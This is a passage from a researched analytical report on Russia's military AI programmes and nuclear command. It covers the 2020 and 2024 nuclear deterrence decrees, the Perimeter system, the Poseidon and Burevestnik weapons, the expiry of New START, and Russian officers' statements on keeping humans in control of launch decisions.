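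The United States publishes its equivalent rule, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires legal reviews and, for some autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. "Appropriate" is vague, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior approval in cases of urgent military need, but anyone can read and criticise the waiver clause. Russia asks other states to trust national rules instead of a treaty, and that request would be more persuasive if they could read Russia's.

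### Money, chips and specialists

Russia doesn't publish what it spends on military AI, and the total would be hard to work out even from secret budgets, because AI is a component of so many weapons programmes. Figures for civilian AI spending give a rough idea of the government's priorities, at least up to early 2023.

The government's 2019 AI roadmap, which Sberbank prepared, called for 56.8 billion roubles of state money over four years. The December 2022 version allowed 24.6 billion over seven years, which cut the annual average by three quarters, from about 14 billion to 3.5 billion. The money expected from outside the budget fell from 334 billion roubles to 111 billion, over a longer period, and the forecast for the Russian market in AI products fell from 160 billion to 14 billion. According to the Russian press, the government had already cut its federal AI project from 124.8 billion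 roubles to 27.7 billion in 2020, during the pandemic. All these figures are plans or forecasts that predate the 2024 strategy, so current spending can't be inferred from them. Military funding may have risen once the war made drones urgent.

Sanctions made advanced chips harder to get. Nvidia, the American company whose processors train most large AI models, suspended sales to Russia in 2022. The Ministry of Digital Development claimed in January 2023 that sanctions had not complicated Russian companies' work on AI in any way, since most algorithms are free to download. Those algorithms still need processors to run on, however, and Zysk considers the real situation "rather bleak". Samuel Bendett, the specialist on Russian military robotics, was less pessimistic about supply. He told Fox News in 2024 that Russia can evade many sanctions through willing partners, or through sellers who don't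 know where the goods are going, and will probably keep some access to technology while it trades with countries like China and India.

The loss of technology workers may be harder to repair. Bendett lists their departure at the start of the invasion among the main obstacles. Zysk adds that some programmers who stayed had their accounts on international platforms blocked. Foreign companies left too, and Gref, who has good reason to defend Russian business, warned that there would be no innovation without competition.

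These shortages affect some kinds of military AI more than others. According to CSIS, Russian military specialists rate their own technology for analysing images and other sensor data at six to nine on a nine-step readiness scale, where nine means proven in use, and their technology for analysing text at one to three. Programs that recognise a tank can be small enough to run on a drone, and the war supplies plenty of footage to train them. Large language models need far more computing power, and the Russian military has no certified ones in operational use. The military is therefore much closer to having machines that pick out targets than machines that read reports and advise a commander.

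### Foreign models and help from China

Russian developers get around part of the problem with open-weight models. The maker of such a model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it without permission. CSIS found that Russian developers adapt the Chinese Qwen, the American LLaMA and the French Mistral for military use on closed networks, and that Russian start-ups and research groups also use the Chinese DeepSeek. Export controls can do very little about a model already on a Russian server. Adapting these models saves the enormous cost of training one from nothing, but Russian engineers then depend on foreign companies' choices about training data, and on those companies continuing to publish good models.

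On 10 April 2026, Putin said that Russia could guarantee its security and defence capabilities only with its own language models, according to TASS's *Russia needs to develop its own LLMs to guarantee its progress*. TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models* reports that he wanted Russian companies to handle the full cycle of development so that Russian engineers could control every parameter.

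A law signed by Russia's president in July 2026 covers AI models with at least a billion parameters. It creates two protected categories, "sovereign" and "national", whose data processing must take place in Russia with Russian companies involved. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), the government may now decide when sensitive systems, such as state information systems, must use these models exclusively. If the government applied this requirement strictly to the military, engineers might have to give up some of the foreign models they rely on. Russia has domestic language models, including GigaChat and YandexGPT, which large companies already use.

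Russia has found it easier to reduce its dependence on foreign technology in operating systems than in AI. In 2013 the Defence Ministry adopted Astra Linux, which the Russian company RusBITech had built on free software, as the standard for its automated command systems, where it replaced Microsoft Windows. The ministry can read and change all of Astra Linux's code, whereas nobody can inspect a neural network in the same way, even with all its parameters.

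Russia's cooperation with China on AI seems more modest than the two governments' talk of partnership suggests. Joint AI research began growing steadily in 2016, according to Zysk, and has included robotics, telecommunications and microelectronics. In 2020 the two countries added a two-year programme of scientific and technological cooperation, but the pandemic shifted much of the attention to health. Zysk found that the cooperation remained fairly limited in scope and that China was becoming the dominant partner. American export controls also restrict China's access to advanced chips, so it has fewer to spare for Russia.

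Most recently, on 18 November 2026, Vesti reported the adoption of an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in 2025. The agreement is not evidence of joint work on weapons. The public case that Russia depends on China rests mainly on components and on models that anyone can download, neither of which requires the two armies to share military AI.

### Do any of these bodies have a role in nuclear command?

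The National Defence Management Centre, the General Staff's headquarters since 2014, includes a separate centre for nuclear forces. Zysk cites reports that the management centre uses AI to collect, select and analyse information and to support decisions. These reports concern the management centre as a whole, which also directs conventional operations. They don't place the software in its nuclear part, so they don't show that AI already helps to run Russia's nuclear forces.

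Russia is also developing a command system, called ISBU, that uses AI to suggest courses of action to military leaders. The armed forces reportedly first tried it in a large exercise in 2019. It is relevant to how Russian generals might make decisions in a war, but it isn't evidence of a role in launching nuclear weapons either.

The Advanced Research Foundation, ERA, the AI department and the companies have no documented role in nuclear command, though some of the industry's work concerns nuclear weapons. Zysk's examples include Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and elements of AI in the guidance of the Sarmat intercontinental missile. This technology would steer a weapon after somebody had decided to launch it. Zysk treats Perimeter as a product of Soviet automation. Russian writers distinguish automation from "intellectualisation", their word for adding machine learning and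 similar methods.

On 21 December 2022 Putin called for more active use of AI "at all levels of decision-making" in the armed forces, as TASS's *Artificial intelligence to be used in army decision-making* (2022) reported. He was talking about the command of troops, although his words taken literally include the nuclear level. The ministry's public statements usually describe AI as a tool that prepares data for a final human decision, according to Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use*. The 2022 concept is the document most likely to show whether the ministry has made this a rule for AI weapons, but it may not cover nuclear command, since its title refers only to weapons systems.

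## 2018 to 2026: the doctrine that says when Russia would retaliate

Unlike its 2022 concept for AI weapons, Russia's policy on when it might use nuclear weapons is public. Putin outlined the policy at a conference in 2018, set it out in a decree in June 2020 and replaced that decree with a new one in November 2024. The decrees matter for automation because they list the events that might lead to a nuclear strike, some of which Russia's warning system has to detect within minutes.

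### Putin's "reciprocal counter strike"

On 18 October 2018, at the Valdai Club's annual meeting of Russian and foreign specialists, the moderator asked Putin what he had meant by an earlier remark that nobody needs a world without Russia. Putin answered that Russian doctrine has no provision for a pre-emptive strike. Russia would fire only once it knew "for certain" that somebody was attacking its territory, and it would do so while the attacker's missiles were still on their way, a policy known as launch on warning. The official transcript, Kremlin.ru's *Meeting of the Valdai International Discussion Club* (2018), calls this a "reciprocal counter strike", while Radio Farda's *Putin Says Russia Rules Out Launching Preemptive Nuclear Strikes* translates it as "launch under attack".

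This is evidence against Podvig's view that Russia would normally wait for nuclear explosions on its soil before retaliating, but it doesn't refute that view. A president has good reason to make retaliation sound certain in public, and Russia's standing procedures may differ from what he says.

Putin also said Russia would need only "a few seconds" to be sure of an attack. Software can probably calculate where a warhead will land that quickly. But in the Soviet timetable Korobushin described, waiting for radar confirmation took many minutes, and in 2018 Russia's new satellites still left gaps in coverage.

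Putin's promise also left out a case that Russia's written policy covered. The 2014 military doctrine already allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state.

### The 2020 and 2024 decrees compared

Russia first consolidated its nuclear deterrence policy and released it publicly in the 2020 decree, according to *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy* (Bugos, 2020). The comparison below uses CNA's informal translation, *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), and the Russian Foreign Ministry's official one, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), so small differences in wording may come from the translators.

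| Subject | June 2020 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The president | The president |
| Ballistic missiles | Reliable information that missiles attacking Russia or its allies have taken off | The same |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Use on the territory of Russia or its allies | Adds use against Russian forces and facilities abroad |
| Sites needed for retaliation | Enemy action against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Nearly the same |
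| Conventional attack | One that puts "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy | One that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
| Mass air attack | No such clause | Reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have taken off en masse and crossed the border |

The 2024 text describes these events as conditions that "enable the possibility" of nuclear use. They do not oblige Russia to fire, and the text leaves the decision to the president.

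Neither decree mentions artificial intelligence, automation or Perimeter. The closest reference is to an enemy's unmanned combat vehicles, in a list of military dangers. Both texts require forces that can inflict unacceptable damage in any circumstances. Perimeter would help meet that requirement, but submarines would too, so the phrase isn't a hidden reference to Perimeter.

The clause on who decides is a weaker promise of human control than it sounds, partly because it doesn't say who takes over if the president is dead. If the president authorised Perimeter early in a crisis and died an hour later, Russian lawyers could presumably argue that the president had made the decision. The 2024 decree added a principle of centralised command over nuclear weapons, including those outside Russia, which probably means the weapons Russia says it has stationed in Belarus. Taken literally, this principle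 is hard to reconcile with Perimeter, which passes launch authority to a few officers in a bunker.

Neither decree defines "reliable" data. Neither requires that two kinds of sensor agree, as the American procedure does, or that a person check the result, so a program's output could in principle qualify. Russia could argue that a published standard would tell an attacker which sensors to blind. Both decrees also make it a principle to keep enemies uncertain about the scale, time and place of a nuclear response. That uncertainty may deter an enemy, but uncertainty about how carefully Russia checks for false alarms mostly adds to the danger. Russia could say, without naming the sensors, that it requires independent confirmation.

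The ballistic missile clause deliberately covers any ballistic missile, whatever its warhead. Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025), in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, connect this to the W76-2, a five-kiloton American warhead that flies on the same submarine missile as much larger ones. Russia can't tell from radar which warhead is coming, so it threatened to retaliate against any of them, which discourages the United States from firing even a small one. Kaushal and Dolzikova call this threat rational, but it also made it harder for Russia to use a small nuclear weapon itself, because the United States might answer with a W76-2 and Russia would then have to treat that as the start of an all-out attack.

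They see 2020 as a break in Russian policy for this reason, whereas Sokov (2020), in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, found little new and a "remarkable consistency" over two decades. The two views are closer than they appear, because the threshold for answering a conventional attack had not changed, as Sokov's reading suggests, but the list of specific triggers was more detailed than before.

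The 2024 decree lowered that threshold, at least on paper, because a country can face a critical threat to its territory long before its existence is in danger. The decree also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state takes part or supports it, which describes how Russia sees Ukraine and its Western suppliers. *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* (Liang and Mutalov, 2024) reports that Putin announced the main changes on 25 September 2024, after a yearlong review by officials from several ministries. He signed the decree on 19 November, two days after news broke that the United States had let Ukraine fire American ATACMS missiles into Russia. The review had started long before that news, although the timing of the signing looks like a warning.

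It is less clear how much the new wording changed in practice. Ifri, a French research institute, notes that some experts played the 2024 decree down while others saw a new and more aggressive doctrine in it. Yulia Savenko, in a December 2026 article for the Russian news site Pronedra, points out that the decree gives no scale for measuring when a threat becomes critical. Ukrainian troops had entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and Putin said the following May that there had been no need for nuclear weapons. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons* argues that Russia undermined its own 2020 doctrine by threatening escalation over Western tanks, jets and rockets and then doing nothing. Even the "special regime" that Putin announced for his nuclear forces at the start of the invasion did not change how the units operated. Estonia has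 an interest in persuading its allies that the threats are empty, but the record of unfulfilled threats supports the paper's argument.

### Sorting a mixed air raid

The biggest change for the warning system in 2024 was the clause on mass air attack. A ballistic missile gives off a bright plume and follows a predictable path, and the decree's condition for ballistic missiles applies whatever they carry. Aircraft, cruise missiles and drones are much harder to identify because they fly low, change course and arrive mixed together, and many are decoys.

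Suppose 300 objects cross the border about 450 kilometres from Moscow: 180 attack drones, 80 decoys and 40 cruise missiles. The drones fly at 180 kilometres an hour and would need two and a half hours to reach the capital. The cruise missiles fly at 900 kilometres an hour and would need 30 minutes, or ten if they were aimed at a radar 150 kilometres inside Russia. If the leaders want 20 of the 30 minutes for deciding and launching, the crews have ten minutes to classify everything. A single crew would have two seconds per object, or 20 seconds if ten crews divided the objects equally.

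The crews can tell drones from cruise missiles fairly well by their speed. But a decoy can carry reflectors that make it look bigger on radar, and radar can't show whether a cruise missile has a nuclear warhead. Russia's own Kh-101, for example, has a nuclear version, the Kh-102, that looks almost the same from outside. The crews would have to guess from flight paths and the political situation whether this was another conventional raid or an attack on the command system.

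This is an obvious job for machine learning, but a dangerous one. Suppose a program wrongly marks only one conventional object in a hundred as a possible nuclear weapon. In a raid of 300 conventional objects, it would raise about three false alarms on average. If its errors were independent, the chance of it raising none would be about 5 percent. Engineers could make the program less sensitive, but it would then be more likely to miss a real nuclear missile. Russia has plenty of recordings of drones and cruise missiles from the war to train such a program on, but none of a nuclear attack.

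The example assumes that Russia would connect its air-defence data to its nuclear decisions. There is no public evidence of how it does this, but the clause gives Russia a reason to, because somebody has to tell the president that a "massive" attack has crossed the border. The decree doesn't say how many objects make an attack massive.

Russian planners were probably thinking of NATO when they wrote the doctrine. Kaushal and Dolzikova describe years of Russian military articles about an "integrated massed aerospace attack". A typical estimate was 1,100 to 1,300 aircraft and 1,500 cruise missiles, arriving in five or six waves. The Russian writers feared that such an attack, though conventional at first, could destroy mobile missile launchers and prepare the way for a nuclear strike.

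Ukraine's raids seem to have met the literal wording of the clause anyway. An Associated Press report in the Winnipeg Free Press, *Putin issues decree opening door to state control of key sites* (2026), describes months of deep and increasingly accurate strikes on oil facilities and commercial centres. Putin responded that August with a decree allowing the government to take over infrastructure whose owners failed to protect or repair it. So Russian leaders evidently don't treat every large raid as a nuclear matter, which is reassuring. But it also means that officers get used to seeing the clause's conditions met without a nuclear response, and they might be slow to recognise a more serious attack that came during such a raid.

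### The strikes on the warning radars

The 2020 decree was still in force when Ukrainian drones struck the Armavir radars in May 2024 and reportedly hit the one at Orsk three days later. Analysts immediately pointed to the decree's clause on sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response, since an early-warning radar is about the clearest example of such a site.

American officials raised their concerns with Ukraine. One told the *Washington Post* that Russia might think its ability to deter the United States was under attack. Theodore Postol, an American physicist who studies missile defence, argued that the radars were especially important because Russian satellites provided so little warning. A Ukrainian official, however, explained to the newspaper that the radars helped Russia track Ukrainian drones and missiles.

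Whether the strikes met the condition depends on which kind of response they had to disrupt. Launch on warning needs radar, while a retaliatory strike doesn't. A gap in coverage to the south could have delayed an alert or left a satellite warning unconfirmed. But Russia had other radars around its borders, and an attack by a few Ukrainian drones didn't look like the start of an American first strike. The Russian leadership seems to have drawn that conclusion, since it made no nuclear response. Six months later it kept the clause almost word for word in the new decree.

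The clause doesn't specify the means of attack either. It refers to enemy actions that affect critical sites, which could include a cyberattack as well as a drone strike. If a program failed during a crisis, it could look as if an enemy had disabled it. The more Russia relies on programs that are hard to inspect, the longer its engineers would need to find the cause.

### Poseidon and Burevestnik

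In March 2018, seven months before the Valdai meeting, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons to parliament. Two of them are uncrewed and powered by a small nuclear reactor. Poseidon is a very large torpedo meant to cross an ocean and explode near a coast. Burevestnik is a cruise missile whose range is in theory almost unlimited. Kaushal and Dolzikova consider Poseidon a hedge against an American first strike, because Russia could use it to retaliate without getting past missile defences. They also doubt that Putin announced these weapons because they were ready, since Burevestnik had significant test failures.

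In August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists, and American officials linked the accident to Burevestnik. On 26 October 2025 General Gerasimov told Putin that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October. That is roughly 930 kilometres an hour, about the speed of an airliner. Norway's intelligence service confirmed a launch from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, but the distance and duration are Russian claims. On 29 October Putin announced that a submarine had released a Poseidon, which had then started its reactor and run on it for some time. He did not say how far it travelled. Both tests were of propulsion and didn't involve a nuclear explosion.

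Once launched, either weapon has to do much on its own. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a Poseidon running deep would be out of contact for most of its journey. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would take more than three days to travel 8,000 kilometres. It would have to track its position without satellite signals, avoid the seabed, control its reactor and cope with faults without an engineer. Burevestnik is easier to reach by radio, but it would still have to follow its route for hours and correct its own navigation errors. Either weapon may use machine learning for some of these tasks, and Zysk lists Poseidon among the Russian industry's AI projects, but much of this could also be done with fixed rules.

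A person could still choose Poseidon's target and order its launch, and the weapon would only have to travel there. An ordinary ballistic missile also flies by itself and can't be recalled. The main difference is that Poseidon travels by itself for longer. If it travels to fixed coordinates, it doesn't select its own target, so it isn't an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. It would also fall outside the definition Russia proposed in Geneva in 2019, which excludes munitions.

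Automating the launch decision would be a much bigger step, because a program would have to determine that an attack was real and that retaliation was justified. A Poseidon could combine both kinds of automation if Russia sent it out in a crisis to wait near an enemy coast. It would need a reliable way to receive an order to attack or return. If its designers instead programmed it to attack whenever it lost contact for too long, they would recreate the timer version of Perimeter that Soviet planners rejected, with the added problem that losing contact is normal underwater. There is no public evidence that Russia has designed it this way.

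Both weapons are slow, so they are of little use for launch on warning. As retaliatory weapons, they could ease the pressure on a Russian leader to fire early, which was Yarynich's argument for Perimeter. But Russia already has ballistic missile submarines for retaliation, and the new weapons have reactors that can fail during a test.

### Medvedev and the "Dead Hand"

Perimeter returned to the news on 31 July 2025 because of a quarrel on social media between Donald Trump and Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. Trump had shortened his deadline for Russia to end the war in Ukraine, and Medvedev replied that each ultimatum was a step towards war with the United States. Trump called him a "failed former President" and told him to watch his words. Medvedev then wrote on Telegram that Trump should remember his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous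 the "Dead Hand" could be.

The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were "more than just that". He didn't say whether the submarines carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered, or whether either had changed course. The United States always keeps submarines with nuclear missiles at sea, so the order may have changed little. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, made much the same point a few days later and said everyone should be very careful with nuclear rhetoric.

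Medvedev has no known role in launching nuclear weapons, and he used the Western nickname for the system. His post is evidence that a senior official found Perimeter useful as a threat. Soviet leaders kept the system secret and never used it that way. The threat was odd because, by most accounts, Perimeter acts only after nuclear explosions in Russia, and Trump was threatening sanctions. Mentioning Perimeter in response blurs the difference between retaliation after a nuclear attack and escalation over an economic dispute. A careful description of the system would have been better for deterrence.

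### After New START

In 2010, as president, Medvedev signed New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic weapons. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, according to the German broadcaster DW, and expired on 5 February 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a statement on the expiry that the two arsenals were without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

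Russia had already suspended New START in February 2023, while promising to respect its numerical limits until it expired, and the United States did the same. The 2020 decree had listed compliance with arms control obligations first among the principles of nuclear deterrence, but the 2024 decree dropped that principle.

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). When the treaty ended, the Russian Foreign Ministry declared in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) that neither side had any remaining obligations. Six days later the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.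 The two statements are compatible because Russia claimed the freedom to build more but chose not to for now. However, nobody can carry out inspections to check that Russia is keeping its promise.

Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, which refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller. His officials also want to count all Russian nuclear weapons, including "novel" systems, which presumably means Poseidon and Burevestnik. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators that Russia could get ahead in a race to put more warheads on existing missiles. Such a race would also make warning more urgent, because a silo missile with several warheads is a more tempting target than one with a single warhead, and a leader who waits through an alarm would lose more warheads if the attack were real.

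By August Russia and the United States were still not negotiating, and a source told *Kommersant* that Russia saw no point in further proposals. In late September Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). A few days later The Moscow Times quoted Putin on the need to ensure that nobody ever uses weapons of mass destruction (*Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk*, 2026).

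Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on in 1985. It also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Neither passage mentions warning systems or artificial intelligence, although the dialogue could easily include both. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

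Eight days later Pavel Fradkov, a Russian deputy defence minister, said on television that his ministry was giving priority to building facilities for new weapons and for the nuclear forces, according to Lemon (2026) in *Russia Prioritizing Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure as NATO Tensions Spike*.

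## 2019 to 2026: what Russian officers and analysts say about AI in nuclear command

Russia's nuclear decrees leave the launch decision to the president and don't mention artificial intelligence, so any account of AI's role in Russian nuclear command has to rely on speeches, interviews and journal articles by officers, officials and researchers. Almost all of these people say that a person will keep the final decision. They say much less about how much of the work before that decision machines already do, and some of their statements are hard to reconcile.

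### A survey of the Russian debate

The most detailed guide to these statements is *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a 38-page study from the European Leadership Network, a pan-European security organisation. Its author, Oleg Shakirov, is a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University who used to work at the PIR Center and the Russian Diplomatic Academy. He relied mainly on Russian military journals for early warning, command and the day-to-day running of the nuclear forces, and used international relations journals for strategic stability and arms control. The two sets of journals only occasionally share authors, and Russians don't seem to have a common vocabulary for AI.

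Notes on the study, posted on the note-sharing website Knowt, describe a strong consensus among Russian military scholars that people must stay in the control loop of nuclear weapons. The same scholars are enthusiastic about military AI in general. Shakirov quotes Vasily Burenok, who considers AI one of the main directions of scientific progress. Burenok heads the Defence Ministry's 46th Central Research Institute, which became the ministry's leading research organisation for military AI in 2021. Andrei Kokoshin, a former deputy defence minister, wants AI to give commanders a clear picture of events even during a cyberattack. Many authors see an arms race between the United States and China, and want Russia to adopt "mirror measures" so that AI doesn't give the Americans military dominance.

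A group of Defence Ministry researchers imagined two ways AI could affect deterrence. It could make deterrence so dependable that nobody attacks, or one side could wrongly believe that AI has given it an assured advantage, leading to a war that nobody intended. Other writers fear that American cruise missiles could use AI to fly very low in constantly regrouping swarms and destroy Russia's nuclear forces.

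A survey of journals is limited evidence, because officers write articles to propose systems as well as to describe existing ones, and a serving officer is unlikely to argue in print against official policy. The consensus on human control may therefore partly reflect what authors are allowed to publish. The survey also came out a year before the 2024 nuclear decree.

The network commissioned similar surveys of Chinese, French and British thinking, and Saltini (2023) drew on all four surveys in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*. The US State Department paid for the research. Experts from the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty met at a workshop, where they used two tabletop exercises to explore how a crisis might unfold if one side believed its adversary had put AI into its nuclear command. Saltini concluded that all five governments see value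 in AI for early detection and decision support and accept the idea of keeping humans in the loop, but she found it unclear how far they mean the same thing by that phrase.

### "Automated" but not "automatic"

The most authoritative Russian statement on AI in nuclear command comes from Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces. According to Knowt's notes, he said that the system for delivering combat orders is automated but not automatic, so a person has to act before an order goes out. He also said that advances in AI would not lead the force to give up its human duty shifts.

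Karakaev knows how the system works, and his statement partly goes against his interests. A commander who wanted retaliation to look unstoppable would do better to claim that a machine could order it, because an enemy can kill a duty crew. But Karakaev also has good reason to reassure the public that no computer can start a nuclear war. The notes paraphrase him without giving a date or place of publication. He has commanded the force since 2010, so he may have spoken before or after much of the building work at Object 1335, the bunker in the Urals.

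His statement also seems to conflict with Viktor Khalin's. Khalin, a retired general who worked on the bunker's upgrade, wrote that the system can run in both automated and automatic mode. Both men used the same pair of terms, so loose vocabulary probably doesn't explain the difference. Karakaev may have meant the normal chain from the General Staff to the missile crews, while Khalin meant the backup chain that includes Perimeter. Or Karakaev may have been describing how the force operates, and Khalin what the equipment can do. In either case, Karakaev's statement could be true even if an automatic mode exists.

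Igor Fazletdinov, a Russian military scholar, argues that no level of AI should exclude people from the control loop of nuclear weapons. This is a recommendation, and he could make it even if the equipment could already work without people. Writers who cite him alongside Karakaev as evidence of Russian practice mistake his recommendation for a description of that practice.

Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a Moscow institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, gave the fullest analysis in an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, written in about 2019. He treats Perimeter as another circuit in the command system. He says it could issue and carry out launch orders by itself only in theory, and that a person always remains in the decision-making chain. But he considers a fully automatic retaliatory strike technically feasible. If relations between the nuclear powers worsened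 quickly, he writes, the question of giving machines authority in advance "may well return to the agenda".

The word "return" fits the Soviet history, in which designers proposed automatic triggers and the military rejected them. Stefanovich cites no document or official for his claim that a person always remains in the chain, so his article is an informed reading of the public record and can't settle the disagreement between Karakaev and Khalin.

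Karakaev's more recent interviews add little about AI in command. He speaks to the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* each December. TASS's *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces to be equipped with modern UAVs* (2025) covered the latest interview, in which he said his force had more than doubled its drone fleet in a year, had formed an Unmanned Systems Service, and planned to acquire drones for reconnaissance and strike missions. TASS reported nothing from him about AI in command. In an earlier December interview, covered in TASS's *Russian Strategic Missile Forces fully ready to perform missions*, he said only that the control system "consistently demonstrates its reliability".

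### Known and claimed uses

Russian officers use the term "artificial intelligence" broadly. The 2009 *Encyclopaedia of the Strategic Missile Forces* defines it as research into models and devices that imitate human intellectual activity in military affairs. Stefanovich explains that this includes both neural networks and "expert systems", programs that apply stored knowledge to practical problems. Expert systems have existed for decades, and many consist of fixed rules.

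According to a NATO Defense College review of his work, Burenok criticises a "fashionable tendency" in Russia to describe even simple automated command systems as AI.

These are the main uses that officers and analysts have described publicly. "Inferred" means someone deduced the use from other evidence.

| Area | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding missile bases | Remote-controlled guns; the Dym-2 system, which also has an autonomous mode | Deployed |
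| Guarding missile bases | Gun turrets that recognise people and objects with neural networks | Proposed |
| Maintenance | A neural network that predicts when missile parts will wear out | Tested, on air conditioners |
| Logistics | Automated supply of mobile missile units | Proposed |
| Communications | Programs that find the best route for messages | Proposed |
| Early warning | Automatic detection of launches, with a check by crews | Deployed; no evidence of machine learning |
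| Early warning | Neural networks that process radar images | Proposed |
| Missile defence | Automatic tracking by the Don-2N radar near Moscow | Deployed; no evidence of machine learning |
| Planning and decision support | "Elements of AI" that help with decisions about the nuclear forces | Deployed, according to Stefanovich, who gives no details |
| Targeting | Image recognition that finds targets and helps to distribute warheads | Proposed |
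| Missile guidance | Programs that steer hypersonic gliders and decoys | Proposed |
| Launch orders | AI software at the core of Perimeter | Inferred, on very weak evidence |

The best evidence of deployment is for the machines that guard the bases. The missile division at Kozelsk has remote-controlled guns, and launch sites for the Yars and Avangard missiles have Dym-2, which combines thermal cameras with weapons that fire in salvos. Dym-2 can work under human control or autonomously, but it is unclear whether it can open fire in autonomous mode. If it can, most states at the Geneva talks would call it an autonomous weapon, though Russia's narrower definition would exclude it. Engineers are still working on neural networks that could tell friend from foe, so a machine that fired by itself today might well hit Russian troops.

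Some of this work concerns maintenance and logistics, far from any launch decision. In 2018 researchers built a neural network to estimate how much longer the parts of old missile systems would last, and tried it on air-conditioning equipment. In 2015 a group from the Rocket Forces' academy published a mathematical model of automated supply for mobile missile units. By their calculation, automation would make the whole management cycle 1.9 times faster, with information processing 2.8 times faster but decision-making only 1.3 times faster. The group also expected orders to be twice as likely to get through during a nuclear attack or heavy jamming. These results come from a model, not a trial with real units.

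Supply software could still affect nuclear command indirectly. If a program that schedules fuel and spare parts sent an unusual number of mobile launchers out of their garrisons at once, American satellites would detect the same kind of dispersal as if Russia were preparing for war. The European Leadership Network study recommends that governments examine how AI in such auxiliary systems could affect the critical ones.

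### Who checks a warning?

Early warning matters more because a mistake there could lead a president to launch. Yury Anoshko, who heads a company that works on Russia's warning radars, accepts AI for calculations and for finding faults in the stations. But he insists that people must make any decision based on the warning data. He says a software error could have "irreversible consequences" and cites the film *Terminator* as a warning.

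Sergei Suchkov, who headed the Main Centre for Missile Attack Warning, described how the warning system detected a North Korean missile launch in March 2022. In his account, quoted by Shakirov, the radars and command posts worked automatically, but the crews analysed the missile's flight and then made "the final decision" on whether the launch was real.

This is the best public example of human control in the Russian nuclear forces, because it concerns officers' actions rather than their promises. It does not fit easily with Ryabikhin's account of the older Oko satellites, which left operators a much smaller role. Suchkov may have been describing a later arrangement, or one that applies to radar. His crews also had an easy case, because one North Korean missile in peacetime leaves time for a thorough analysis, while several hundred missiles from the United States would leave a few minutes.

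Time is even shorter in missile defence. The Don-2N radar can track more than 100 complex ballistic targets automatically, though an operator still has to press a button before the interceptors launch. Those interceptors are generally thought to carry nuclear warheads, so this is also a nuclear launch decision, although a defensive one. With incoming warheads seconds away, an operator can hardly examine 100 tracks one by one, so pressing the button probably means accepting the radar's picture as a whole.

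Officials have been vaguer about planning and command. TASS's *Belousov notes importance of new weapons, robotics in modern warfighting* reported that in September 2024 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov told cadets at the Rocket Forces' academy that AI was one way to keep improving the control system. He could have meant anything from message routing to advice on targets. In 2021 Matvienko and Uvarov listed eight kinds of task for AI in the Rocket Forces, including decision support in combat, biometric identity checks and the design of telecommunications networks.

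The strongest recent sign of official interest is Russia's armaments programme for 2027 to 2036. Sokolov, a Ukrainian military analyst, reports in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, citing TASS, that the programme includes plans for AI in the strategic nuclear forces, among many other areas. He thinks this raises serious concerns about experiments in nuclear command, but that is his inference. The strategic nuclear forces include missiles, submarines, guards and repair shops as well as command posts, and his example is the Poseidon torpedo. The programme does show that Russia intends to put more AI somewhere in these forces.

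### Will Russia automate further?

Russia's history and its highly centralised command are both reasons to expect it to keep a person at the final step of a nuclear launch. Soviet commanders had working designs for an automatic trigger and, by most accounts, chose a duty crew instead. A president who insists on deciding personally when to use nuclear weapons would, by automating the decision, give up some of that power to whoever wrote and tested the program. The officers and scholars whom Shakirov surveyed also prefer to keep a person in that role, at least in print.

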